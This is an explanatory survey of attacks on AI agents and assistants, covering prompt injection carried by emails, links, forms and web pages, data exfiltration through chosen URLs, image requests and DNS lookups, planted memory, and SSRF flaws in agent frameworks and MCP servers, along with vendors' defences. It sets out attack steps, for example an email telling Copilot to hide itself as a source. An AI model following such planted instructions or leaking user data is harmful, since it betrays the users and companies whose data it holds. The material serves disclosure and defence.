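OpenAI then restricted ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it received them. ChatGPT would not add anything to the end of an address, even when explicitly told to. This blocked the method behind ShadowLeak, in which the agent added private data to an address from the email.

In January 2026, Radware's *ZombieAgent* described a way around the new rule. The attacker's email contained a set of complete addresses, and ChatGPT spelled out the private data by opening certain ones in a certain order. This followed the rule because ChatGPT never altered an address. No single request contained personal details, so a filter that checked requests one at a time would have found none.

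Radware also got an attack to persist in ChatGPT's memory, the feature that stores facts about a user between conversations. OpenAI had tried to separate memory from connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as Gmail, by blocking memory in any chat that had already used a connector. But ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use a connector. A file that the user shared once could therefore plant instructions in memory that kept leaking data from later chats. In another test, the researchers altered a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

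The attack could also spread, because the agent could leak email addresses from the user's inbox to a server, which would then send the same email to each address.

OpenAI fixed the flaw in December 2025. *ChatGPT falls to new data pilfering attack* (2026) reports that after the fix, ChatGPT would open a link from an email only if the link appeared in a well-known public index or the user had provided it in the chat.

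The dates that researchers published show how much repair times varied:

| Flaw | Report to the vendor | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Image loading in Bing Chat | 2023 | May 2023 |
| Image loading in ChatGPT | Early 2023 | December 2023, in part |
| Trusted Bing links that redirect | 10 December 2024 | None when Tenable published |
| Prompts submitted through a link | 15 April 2025 | 30 April 2025 |
| ShadowLeak | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 |
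| ZombieAgent | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |

### OpenAI's public-index check

On 28 January 2026, OpenAI published the reasoning behind its new rule. A web address that is already public, independently of any user's conversation, is much less likely to contain that user's private data. An address that an agent has just composed from the contents of someone's mailbox will almost never be public already.

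OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that finds and records public web addresses, as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to conversations, accounts or personal data. Before an agent automatically loads a page or an image, the software compares the full address with those the crawler has recorded. If the address is among them, the agent can load it. Otherwise, the software either has the agent try a different site or shows the user a warning that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. The user can decide whether to open it.

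OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites and found it insufficient, partly because of redirects like those that Tenable had used. A strict list would also cause many false alarms, and people who see too many warnings start clicking through them without thinking. The index check reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them. A link to a private shared document or to the tracking page for one customer's parcel may never appear in a public index, so the user would see a warning for a safe link.

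*Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, an accompanying paper from OpenAI, describes the design. According to Embrace The Red, the software uses the crawler's records as an allowlist and treats a newly composed address as unsafe. As far as Rehberger understands the product, an address that the user types into the chat also counts as safe for that session.

The paper acknowledges that an agent can still reveal information by choosing among addresses that are all in the index. ZombieAgent exploited the same weakness, but an attacker must now use addresses that the crawler has already recorded. Rehberger described the idea in 2023 and thinks it is still practical for small amounts of data, because many ordinary websites already have enough indexed pages. Even so, Rehberger calls the new check a significant improvement.

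Rehberger suggests two additions. The first is to store each response for a few minutes, so that a repeated visit sends no new request. The second is to refuse to open the same address twice in a session. Either would make a long message harder to send, though some information could still leak. Rehberger had not tested whether OpenAI already does either.

### Anthropic's restriction on composed addresses

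When Anthropic introduced its web fetch tool for developers on 10 September 2025, the tool could already fetch only addresses from the conversation, as Willison (2025) noted at the time in *Claude API*. OpenAI's software enforces its rule by checking an index, whereas Anthropic's needs to check only the conversation.

The two rules can give opposite results for the same address. Claude cannot open a well-known public page until its address appears in the conversation, for example in search results. An obscure address in a stranger's email would fail OpenAI's index check but can pass Anthropic's rule, which accepts addresses in the results of tools that the developer's own program runs. If one of those tools returns an email, Claude may fetch the links in it. Anthropic's rule prevents the model from writing private data into an address, but a stranger can still supply one.

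Anthropic excludes addresses that come from its code execution tool. Otherwise, Claude could get around the restriction by running a short program that added private text to an address and returned the result.

Until July 2026, Claude could also open links that it found in pages it had already fetched. According to dyb's online essay *The Read-Only Lie*, the researcher Ayush Paul published an attack on 9 July that used this permission. Paul built a website for an invented coffee shop, where each page offered further links and the ones Claude followed revealed what it knew about the user. In *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, Willison (2026) reports that Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude had stored as memories of earlier conversations. The site showed the planted text only to Claude, so a person who checked the page in a browser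 would not have seen it.

The site's owner had written all of these addresses, and Claude leaked the private information through its choice of which links to follow, as in ZombieAgent. In its June documentation, Anthropic had listed links in fetched pages among the permitted sources and warned of a remaining risk, so the attack used a documented permission rather than a fault in the code that enforced the rule.

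Anthropic told Paul it had already identified the problem internally, and it did not pay a reward. It closed the gap by stopping the fetch tool from following links found in pages it had fetched. This also prevents some useful browsing. For example, an assistant reading a museum's opening hours can no longer follow the page's link to a holiday notice unless the user supplies the link or a search returns it.

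The repair may not cover developers' own products. Willison describes the flaw in Claude's regular chat application, and the Japanese version of Anthropic's developer documentation still listed earlier fetch results as a permitted source in August 2026. The translation may have been out of date, but if it was accurate, developers who combine web fetch with private data still have to guard against the gap that Paul used.

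### What the rules guarantee

The one guarantee OpenAI claims for its index check is that an agent will not quietly leak a user's data through the address itself. That claim is fair for text written into an address, and Anthropic's rule provides much the same protection. It is too broad if it also covers leaks through which address the agent chooses, which OpenAI's own paper treats as a remaining risk.

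If an agent may open only *n* addresses and an attacker can see which ones it requests, each request reveals at most log₂ *n* bits, and *k* requests reveal at most *k* × log₂ *n*. With 1,000 addresses and a limit of five requests, the maximum is about 50 bits, or roughly ten letters of a name. By comparison, a single 250-character address that the agent writes itself could hold a couple of sentences.

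These rules therefore make stealing a long document much slower, but they protect short secrets less. An attacker needs only two addresses to learn whether a mailbox mentions a planned takeover. Limiting the number of requests helps, and Anthropic lets developers set a limit. Failed fetches, which can also leak data, count towards it.

Redirects are a greater risk when a rule trusts whole domains than when it requires an exact address. If a domain is trusted, the model can write private text into an address there, and a redirect may forward that text to an outsider. An address that existed before the conversation contains nothing private to forward, although the outsider still learns that a request arrived. Anthropic also warns that a domain name spelled with a similar-looking letter from another alphabet can get past a domain filter.

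Neither rule makes a page safe to read. A page in OpenAI's index or one that Claude found through a search can still contain planted instructions. The ShadowLeak instructions arrived by email, so an address rule could have blocked the leak but would not have stopped the agent from reading them.

A rule also protects only the parts of a product that apply it. Embrace The Red warns that some developers at OpenAI may not know about the index check or fail to use it in a new feature, as happened when the phone and Mac apps lacked url_safe.

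Administrators' settings can also fail to prevent leaks. In August 2026, PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reported that Rovo, an AI agent from the business software company Atlassian, could leak a company's support tickets and internal documents without a click. The leak bypassed the controls organisations use to restrict Rovo's web searches.

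## Framework tools that could request private network addresses, 2023 to 2026

Besides leaking private text to an outside server, an agent can be made to send requests to a computer that its operator keeps closed to the public. This is a form of server-side request forgery (SSRF). Since 2023, researchers have reported such flaws in LangChain and other tools for building agents, in Microsoft's hosted agent builder and in MCP servers.

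### What a server can reach from inside a network

Companies usually give internal machines numeric addresses that the public internet does not route, and put a firewall in front of them. The firewall protects databases, staff directories and test systems, some with weak logins or none because their builders expected only colleagues to connect. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that some internal services return sensitive information to any program that can send them a web request, and that badly designed ones may run commands. The firewall does little to stop requests from a server already inside the network.

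A server on Azure or on Amazon's or Google's cloud platform can also reach an instance metadata service, which gives the machine facts about itself and temporary access tokens for the account its operator assigned to it. The tokens let the server's programs use the platform's storage and databases without the risk of keeping a password on the disk. The service accepts requests because they come from that machine, so a page-fetching program running there can get a token too. If the program passes the token on, the recipient may be able to use the machine's account until the token expires. Tenable's *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio* describes metadata services as a common target for this reason, and many products refuse requests to them.

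Web developers knew about server-side request forgery (SSRF) long before language models. In an ordinary web application, outsiders usually enter addresses in a field that a programmer can find and check, such as one for a profile picture link. An agent's model can take an address from anywhere in the conversation and use each reply to choose the next address.

Some of the flaws in agent frameworks were in crawlers, which follow links without a model deciding to. Whoever writes a web page can therefore choose the address a crawler requests without having to deceive a model.

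### LangChain's loaders and request tools

Unit 42 found the first flaw in the LangChain series on 13 October 2023. Its public identifier is CVE-2023-46229. LangChain's sitemap loader read a site's sitemap, a file that lists its pages, and fetched every address in it without checking where it led. Anyone who controlled a sitemap could therefore list pages on the private network of whoever ran the loader, and the application would receive the text of those pages along with the public material.

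*FKIE_CVE-2023-46229* (2023), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), instead names the recursive loader, which starts at one page and follows its links. Both accounts refer to the same code change, which LangChain released within a week. According to Unit 42, the change added an allowlist that lets developers control which domains are permitted, and a function that extracts the domain from an address.

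The recursive loader had a setting to keep it on the site where it started. According to NVD's *FKIE_CVE-2024-0243* (2024), the loader would still download a file from an unrelated site if that site's address began with the same characters as the starting site's. Someone who controlled a page on the starting site could link to such an address to make the loader download material from elsewhere.

CVE-2024-3095 is a vulnerability in LangChain's Web Research Retriever, which searched the web and loaded the pages it found without refusing local addresses. The retriever could send only GET requests, but GitHub's *GHSA-Q25C-C977-4CMH* (2024) warns that these could still reveal credentials or change data in some internal systems. In its fix, LangChain requires developers to opt in before using the component and suggests a proxy, an intermediary server that can refuse requests to local addresses.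 LangChain's *allow_dangerous_requests* describes the new opt-in flag as a way to make users acknowledge the risk.

The RequestsToolkit, the subject of CVE-2025-2828, gives a model tools for reading, submitting, changing and deleting data at a web address the model chooses. OpenCVE (2025), a vulnerability tracker, reports that an attacker could use the toolkit to search for open services on the local network, interact with them and read a cloud machine's metadata.

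The record appeared in June 2025, 15 months after LangChain made the change listed as the fix. That change, *Add dangerous parameter to requests tool* (Yurtsev, 2024), prevented the tools from starting unless a developer had turned on a parameter that allows dangerous requests. In a note on the change, Yurtsev doubted that the parameter was necessary and said the documentation already called the tools dangerous.

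The parameter does not block any address, so if a developer has opted in, the application is as exposed on the repaired version as on the earlier one. LangChain's *RequestsToolkit* still carries a warning that users could ask the server to contact a private service that only the server can reach. A security scanner that compares version numbers would nevertheless report the application as fixed.

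In February 2026, the mistake behind CVE-2024-0243 was also found in LangChain's JavaScript version. According to MITRE's *@langchain/community affected by SSRF Bypass in RecursiveUrlLoader via insufficient URL origin validation* (2026), the recursive loader compared addresses by their opening characters, so it could follow a link to an unrelated site. It also accepted links to private addresses, including cloud metadata services. LangChain fixed both flaws, which share the identifier CVE-2026-26019.

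Two weeks later, MITRE's *LangChain Community* (2026) recorded a way around the fix, CVE-2026-27795. The loader checked the first address but let its HTTP client follow redirects automatically, so a public page could pass the check and then redirect the loader to an internal address. The next fix turned off automatic redirects, checked each new destination before contacting it and limited the number of redirects.

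| Flaw and date of record | Component | Missing or faulty check | Severity score out of 10 | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-46229, October 2023 | Sitemap and recursive loaders | No limit on where links led | NVD 8.8 | Version 0.0.317: domain restrictions |
| CVE-2024-0243, February 2024 | Recursive loader | Same-site setting let another site through | huntr 3.7, NVD 8.1 | Version 0.1.0: corrected setting |
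| CVE-2024-3095, June 2024 | Web Research Retriever | Private addresses allowed | GitHub's advisory 4.8; 7.7 added later | Community package 0.2.9: opt-in |
| CVE-2025-2828, June 2025 | RequestsToolkit | Private addresses allowed | huntr 8.4, NIST 10.0 | Community package 0.0.28: opt-in |
| CVE-2026-26019, February 2026 | Recursive loader (JavaScript) | Addresses compared as plain text; private addresses allowed | GitHub 4.1 | Community package 1.1.14: address validation |
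| CVE-2026-27795, February 2026 | Recursive loader (JavaScript) | Redirects not checked | GitHub 4.1, NVD 7.4 | Community package 1.1.18: validation of every redirect |

NIST is the US standards agency that runs NVD, and huntr is a platform that rewards people for reporting flaws in AI software. Their scores differ widely because a library's risk depends on the application built with it, which each scorer has to imagine. For the RequestsToolkit, huntr assumed that an attacker would need extensive privileges and some action by a user, while NIST assumed neither. The 4.8 for the Web Research Retriever is based on an attacker having physical access to the machine, which is hard to reconcile with a flaw that works through web requests. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-3095* (2024) shows that the later score of 7.7 is based on an attack over a network.

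There is little public evidence of attacks using these flaws. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation of CVE-2023-46229 in September 2024, or of the two JavaScript flaws when their records were published. However, Positive Technologies' *PT-2023-29915* (2023), updated in March 2026, lists CVE-2023-46229 as actively exploited. Attacks may have begun after CISA's assessment, or the two organisations may have judged the same evidence differently.

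### What an address check has to cover

The host is the only part of a web address that identifies the machine to contact, so a check has to split the address into its parts and examine the host by itself. Checks that instead compared the opening characters of the address led to CVE-2024-0243 and CVE-2026-26019.

The host is usually a name, which the domain name system translates into the numeric address a computer needs to connect. The owner of a name controls which address it translates to, so an ordinary-looking public name can lead to a private machine. The software therefore has to look up the name and check the resulting address.

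LangChain's package for OpenAI models downloaded and measured images to estimate how much of the model's input they would take up. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2562* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, reports that the package would fetch any address to do this. Version 1.1.9 added a block on private and metadata addresses, a size limit of 50 MB and a five-second timeout.

The new check looked up the domain name once and the download looked it up again, so the owner of the name could supply a public address for the check and a private one for the download. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-41488* (2026), LangChain fixed this in version 1.1.14 of the package. A program can avoid the problem by connecting only to the address it checked.

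The flaw posed little practical danger and had a severity score of only 3.1. The package read an image's dimensions from the downloaded file and never returned the file's contents. At most, an attacker could infer from errors or delays whether an internal machine was accepting connections.

The MCP Registry, a public catalogue of MCP servers, used a list to block requests to private addresses, but the list missed several ranges in IPv6, the newer internet addressing system. OSV's *CVE-2026-44430* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 6.3 and notes that an outsider could exploit it without an account. Version 1.7.7 of the registry's software fixed it.

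Software must repeat all of these checks after a redirect. CVE-2026-27795 and CVE-2026-41488 affected software whose developers had only recently added SSRF protection. In each case, the software approved one destination, but its HTTP client could contact another.

### Copilot Studio and other hosted products

When an application is built with a framework, its operator usually owns the network at risk. A hosted builder instead sends requests from the vendor's servers, which may serve many customers. Tenable found a server-side request forgery flaw, CVE-2024-38206, in the HTTP request step of one hosted builder, Microsoft's Copilot Studio.

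The Copilot Studio step blocked direct requests to Azure's metadata service but not requests redirected there, according to Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio SSRF* (2024). The metadata service also rejects requests whose headers show that another machine forwarded them, but Copilot Studio gave builders enough control over the headers that Tenable's researchers could bypass this check too.

The researchers obtained access tokens for an account belonging to Copilot Studio itself. The account could retrieve the master keys to an internal database, and the database's firewall blocked outside computers but allowed Copilot Studio. The researchers sent further requests from Copilot Studio and confirmed that they could read from and write to the database. They could also contact other machines on the same local network.

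The person building the agent supplied the address, and the request ran when a user typed a chosen phrase. The attack did not require tricking a model. A customer with an ordinary account could have carried it out, so the vendor had to treat its customers as possible attackers.

Tenable tested the flaw from several customer accounts. It saw no other customer's information immediately within reach, but the accounts shared infrastructure, so damage there could have affected many customers. The severity scores again differ, with SecurityWeek reporting 8.5 and Tenable's *CVE-2024-38206* (2024) listing 6.5. Microsoft rated the flaw critical. Tenable reported it on 21 June 2024, and Microsoft announced on 6 August that it had fully mitigated it. Customers did not have to install anything.

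Tenable had recently used the same redirect weakness against Azure AI Studio, Azure ML Studio and Azure Health Bot, which suggests that several Microsoft teams had made the same omission. SearchLeak, a flaw in one of Microsoft's workplace assistants, also relied on a server-side fetch.

Tenable's *TRA-2025-36* (2025) reports a simpler failure in an MCP server that Microsoft hosts for its technical documentation. According to Tenable, a tool meant to read a page of that documentation accepted any host, and anyone could call it without logging in. A tool with such a narrow purpose has little need for a list of forbidden addresses, since an allowlist of Microsoft's documentation sites would cover its normal use.

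### MCP servers and the surveys of them

An MCP server can bring the same weakness into any application that connects to it. Microsoft's MarkItDown server, which converts files and web pages into Markdown, fetches any address it receives, including those of local files. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* warns that if the server runs on an Amazon cloud machine with the older version of the metadata service, an attacker or a manipulated agent could use it to obtain the machine's credentials. The newer version requires a session token, which a tool that can only fetch pages normally cannot request.

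An SSRF flaw is more serious when other machines can contact the MCP server. The security company Bishop Fox describes a server for Atlassian's products that accepted connections from anyone on the same network without a login. Researchers combined its SSRF flaw with a flaw in file downloads. Together, the flaws exposed credentials on a developer's machine and let an attacker run code there. Version 0.17.0 of the server added an allowlist of domains.

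BlueRock, another security company, produced the most widely repeated estimate of how common the problem is. CloudSEK reports that BlueRock analysed more than 7,000 MCP servers and found 36.7% vulnerable to SSRF, which would be roughly 2,600 servers. OpenClawAI, a website about agents, calls them "potentially vulnerable", which fits better with Petri's account that many servers fetch addresses without limits, as MarkItDown does. A server with such a tool may run only on one person's laptop, or behind network rules that stop it from reaching anything private. The 36.7% is therefore better read as a measure of how often the risky feature appears than as a count of servers an outsider could attack.

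Studies that tried to confirm flaws found lower rates. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an AI system searched more than 19,000 repositories of MCP server code, and only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities it flagged were exploitable. Trend Micro estimates that between 600 and 1,650 repositories, or 3.1% to 8.6%, contain an exploitable flaw of some kind. Most of the confirmed flaws were of other types, such as database injection. These figures do not directly contradict BlueRock's, because the samples differ and Trend Micro counted only exploitable flaws.

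Another study from the same company, by TrendAI, found 4,982 issues in 2,259 of 9,695 servers, or about 23%. That count combines SSRF with command injection, unauthorised file access and other flaws, so it cannot show how common SSRF is.

CyberneticsPlus (2026) tested 100 running MCP servers and confirmed 15 vulnerabilities, seven of them SSRF. This is direct evidence that the flaws can be exploited, but the sample is small and the company makes a scanner for such flaws. CyberneticsPlus rates the same flaw as more serious on a server that accepts network connections than on one that a local program starts. SpiderRating's *We Scanned 5,928 MCP Servers, Then Manually Audited the Worst Ones*, from another scanner maker, reports that 14% of its findings were false positives and that three of the six best-known projects it had given a failing grade did not deserve it.

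### Who should restrict the request

Framework authors can argue that a general request tool is supposed to reach any address. Many companies install one so that an agent can use an internal system, and a library has no way to detect which systems its user considers private. Yurtsev wrote in the error message that all tools carry some risk and that developers are responsible for understanding it. LangChain likewise asks deployers in its documentation to control who can use the toolkit and what it can reach on the network.

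Microsoft takes a similar position on MarkItDown. The notice reproduced in Glama's *markitdown-mcp* says the server is for local use with trusted agents, and by default it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* says Microsoft rejected one of OX's reports about the tool because the behaviour was intended.

Critics reply that an intended feature can still be unsafe. CyberneticsPlus considers a server vulnerable by design if it fetches whatever address it receives and has no allowlist. SpiderRating likewise argues that planted instructions can turn a tool that runs commands against the user, even if the feature is deliberate. Even if a user trusts an agent and runs it locally, the agent may read a stranger's web page and pass an address from it to MarkItDown.

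Applications also inherit the defaults of the libraries they are built on. Unit 42 cites LangChain's statement that more than a million people build with its frameworks. If a library allows requests to private addresses by default, each developer who uses it has to notice the risk and write a check. Even LangChain's own developers needed several attempts to write a correct one.

The argument that deployers are responsible is reasonable for the RequestsToolkit, whose purpose is to send requests and whose documentation describes the danger. It is much weaker for the recursive loader, because the setting that was supposed to keep it on one site did not work. It is weaker still for the image-measuring function, since a developer who asks for an estimate of a message's length has little reason to expect a network request.

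A library can also block private addresses by default and let developers permit the few that an application needs. LangChain moved toward this approach in 2026. Its fix for image measurement uses an address check in the framework's core package, where other components can use it too, and lets developers turn off image fetching. Such a check doesn't protect an application that sends requests through another library, so deployers still need network controls, such as an outbound proxy.

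## Workplace assistants with access to company data, 2024 to 2026

Customers connect workplace assistants to private data on purpose, whereas the flaws in agent frameworks let requests reach systems that an operator had meant to keep separate. An assistant that answers questions about contracts has to read them. If it also reads incoming mail or web forms, a stranger's text can end up next to those contracts in the model's input.

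### How an assistant gathers company data

Many workplace assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a company's documents for passages related to a question and adds them to the model's input. Microsoft 365 Copilot runs this search using Microsoft Graph, the service that gives programs access to a customer's data in Microsoft's cloud. The search covers the user's mailbox, stored files and Teams chat history, as well as the company's internal SharePoint sites (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*).

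Suppose an employee asks Copilot what the company has agreed with a supplier. The search might return a confidential draft contract, a chat between two managers and an email from someone claiming to work for the supplier. The employee has permission to open all three, so Copilot can use them. The model's context, which is all the text it can draw on when it answers, now includes both the contract and a stranger's message. The permission system has worked correctly, but it doesn't stop the message from influencing how the model uses the contract.

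Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation". Text from outside the company directs the model to trusted data without the user's consent.

Other products connect through a service account, which belongs to the software rather than to the employee using it. That account may be able to read a whole sales department's records, so text written by an outsider could expose records that the employee has no permission to see.

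### Slack AI

Slack AI, which answers questions about a company's Slack messages, was vulnerable in 2024 to instructions planted in those messages. It searched the user's private messages and every public channel in the workspace, including channels the user had never joined. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes a test in which one user kept an API key, a credential for software, in a private channel. The researchers planted an instruction in a public channel with no other members.

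When the user asked Slack AI for the key, it retrieved both messages and produced a link that contained the key. Clicking the link would have sent the key to the researchers' server. Slack AI cited only the user's own message as its source, so the user was unlikely to notice the planted one.

The attacker had to belong to the same Slack workspace, which ruled out most strangers. However, on 14 August 2024 Slack AI also began to read uploaded files. PromptArmor had finished its tests before this change, but thought it highly likely that a document from outside could have the same effect once an employee uploaded it.

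PromptArmor reported the flaw that same day. Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient and that it intended all workspace members to be able to search public channels. This described the search feature fairly but did not explain how a private key could leave the workspace. According to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*, Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor published its findings.

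### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a single email from any sender expose company data. Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. The attack worked without any clicks if the recipient later asked Copilot a question that made its search retrieve the email. The researchers made this more likely by writing an email that covered many common office subjects.

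One of Microsoft's several safeguards was a classifier that checked incoming text for planted instructions, but the researchers worded the email as a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Ravia considers such messages inherently hard to detect and says that developers lack good collections of real examples for training classifiers.

Copilot also removed external links from its answers. Its filter recognised the usual Markdown notation for a link but missed another valid one. The researchers' first version of the attack used this gap to show the user a link containing private data, but the attack worked only if the user clicked it.

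The same gap applied to images, which a browser requests without a click. Copilot's Content Security Policy blocked requests to unknown domains but allowed many of Microsoft's own, and some services on those domains would fetch content from an outside address. A version of the attack that used SharePoint worked only if the user accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The researchers then found a Teams service that needed no invitation. The browser contacted Microsoft's server, which passed the data to the outside address.

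Copilot normally lists the documents behind an answer, but the email instructed Copilot not to mention it. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the user would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the earlier conversation and any documents the search had retrieved, but not everything the user could open. The files at risk depended on what the employee asked. A question about the holiday rota would have put different files at risk from a question about a planned takeover, and the attacker could not choose when the employee asked either one.

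Reddy and Gujral date Microsoft's first partial repairs to April 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft completed the fix in May. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June. Aim Security's *EchoLeak* says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected.

Aim's accounts differ on whether a customer could have prevented the attack. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator setting would have stopped it. On its page, Aim Security blames Copilot's default configuration and says organisations can set Copilot to ignore external email. Microsoft may have added that setting when it patched the flaw, since Reddy and Gujral mention reports that the patches added options of this kind.

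The severity scores differ too. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records a score of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, although both agree that an attacker needed no account and no action by the user.

Ravia describes EchoLeak as the first zero-click flaw in a major AI application, and Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world one. But Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, says its technology chief, Michael Bargury, had already demonstrated a "0click compromise" of Microsoft 365 Copilot at the Black Hat conference in August 2024. Willison (2025) saw EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak was "real-world" in that it affected a commercial product, but nobody has reported a victim.

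Reddy and Gujral expect that a strict Content Security Policy would have stopped the leak, and that labelling outside text for the model would not have been enough by itself. This fits the published details, but they relied on public reports and did not reproduce the attack or test the defences.

### SearchLeak

A year later, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), a flaw in Copilot Enterprise Search, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches a company's mail, meetings and files. The outside text arrived in a link that the user had to click once, rather than in an email that Copilot retrieved.

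The URL of a Copilot search page can include the search query. According to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), Copilot treated the query as instructions and acted on them as soon as the page opened. Anyone who could send an employee a link by email or chat could therefore give Copilot a task in that employee's name. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so a filter that judges links by their domain would probably have let it through.

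Varonis had already used the same entry point against Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant, in an attack it named Reprompt. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Varonis told Microsoft about Reprompt in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. In April 2025, Tenable had reported links that submitted prompts to ChatGPT. The researchers were surprised that the technique still worked in the enterprise product, which was supposed to have additional safeguards.

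One of those safeguards converted any web code in Copilot's answer into plain text, which cannot load an image. But Copilot did this only after it had finished writing the answer, and the browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so the browser could request an image before the conversion. This is a race condition, a fault in which the outcome depends on which of two operations happens first.

The Content Security Policy still blocked the browser from loading images from an attacker's server. However, it allowed requests to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which has a feature that fetches an image from a given address for analysis. The browser sent its request to Bing, and Bing's server then contacted the attacker's server with the private text in the address. The policy did not block this second request, a server-side request forgery (SSRF), because the browser did not send it.

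Microsoft could have spotted this route earlier. Bing was already on the list of trusted image sources that Ravia published with EchoLeak in 2025, and Tenable had shown that data could be leaked from ChatGPT through Bing links because ChatGPT trusted them. Fixing the Teams service blocked one way to leak data, but any other trusted domain with a service that fetches outside addresses could provide another. Varonis advises security teams to check their lists of trusted domains for such services.

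Copilot could search everything the user had permission to see, including mail, calendar entries and indexed company files. In the demonstration, it put an email's subject line into the image address. Subject lines can contain login codes or other sensitive information, and a stolen code may remain valid for several minutes, long enough to help an attacker enter another account.

Microsoft assigned the CVE on 4 June 2026, and Varonis published its findings on 15 June, after the repair. Varonis does not say when it reported the vulnerability to Microsoft. Microsoft again made the repair on its side, and customers did not need to do anything. According to The Next Web, Microsoft has no evidence of malicious use.

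Microsoft rated the flaw critical, but its numerical score was 6.5, mainly because an attack required the user to click. The Next Web checked a claim that the National Vulnerability Database had scored the flaw 7.5 and found that the database also listed 6.5.

### ForcedLeak and SalesBleed

AI agents that work with customer records can receive a stranger's text through a public form. For example, Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature saves each form submission as a sales lead. Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, can then process that lead.

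ForcedLeak, which the security company Noma disclosed on 25 September 2025, started from such a form. An expired but still trusted domain let researchers collect other leads' email addresses. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Ravia describing ForcedLeak as a variant of EchoLeak aimed at Salesforce. According to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, Noma reported the flaw on 28 July, and Salesforce began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for its agents on 8 September.

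In April 2026, Capsule Security reported more form-based flaws, according to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026). Attackers could use public forms to extract company data through both Agentforce and Copilot Studio. Salesforce and Microsoft both issued patches.

In September 2026, Zenity's research team disclosed SalesBleed, which got around the trusted-address control that Salesforce had introduced after ForcedLeak. The attacker again needed only to submit a Web-to-Lead form. *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) explains that the planted text stayed in the database until an employee asked the agent to process the record, and the agent then treated the text as instructions. The employee did not have to click anything, and the attacker never logged in.

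*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the researchers extracted company names and deal sizes. The agent could have retrieved anything its record-query tool could reach, which typically includes accounts and contacts. The harm from one false lead therefore depended on how much of the database the company had opened to the agent.

Salesforce's control was supposed to remove untrusted links from the agent's output. The researchers evaded it and sent the data out through the domain name system. Looking up a domain name can involve a server that the domain's owner controls, so if the name contains private text, the owner can learn that text even if no page or image loads. A domain name can hold only about 250 characters, but that is enough for a customer's name and the value of a contract.

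三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, reports that the planted text could make the agent post phishing messages in Slack as well as steal data. Employees might well trust a message from their company's own sales agent more than an email from a stranger, and a filter on outgoing customer data would not necessarily catch these messages.

Zenity reported the flaws in June 2026, Salesforce completed its repair on 18 August, and Zenity published its findings on 24 September. The repair stopped the demonstrated attack by closing the bypass in the link control, but an agent may still mistake text in a record for an instruction. Poireault does not say whether anyone used SalesBleed against a real company.

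### EchoLeak, SearchLeak and SalesBleed compared

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | SalesBleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Salesforce Agentforce |
| How outside text entered | An email from any sender | A search prompt inside a link | A public sales form |
| What the assistant could read | Mail, files and chats open to the user; the leak could include anything in the model's context | Mail, calendar entries and indexed files open to the user | Customer records available to the agent's query tool |
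| Safeguards that failed | Instruction classifier, link and image filter, image-source policy | Conversion of web code to plain text, image-source policy | Filter for untrusted web addresses |
| How data could leave | An image request through a Teams service | An image request through Bing's image search | Domain name lookups |
| Click needed | No | One | No |
| Reported to vendor | January 2025 | Date not published | June 2026 |
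| Repaired | May 2025 | By 15 June 2026 | 18 August 2026 |
| Disclosed | 11 June 2025 | CVE on 4 June 2026, details on 15 June | 24 September 2026 |
| Known exploitation | None; Microsoft said no customers were affected | None, according to Microsoft | Not stated |

Several of the weaknesses behind SearchLeak would have seemed minor if a developer had found them separately. Bing's image search is supposed to fetch images from the web, and a delay of a fraction of a second before web code becomes plain text does little harm if nobody outside the company can influence the answer. Varonis stresses that SearchLeak needed all of its parts, because the prompt in the link produced the harmful image and the browser would have blocked the request if it had not gone through Bing.

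Repairing any one part would therefore have stopped the attack as demonstrated. But an attacker can look for a way around each safeguard separately, as Aim's researchers did when they replaced a link with an image and SharePoint with Teams. Safeguards can also fail together, as in EchoLeak, where one gap in how the filter read Markdown let both links and images through.

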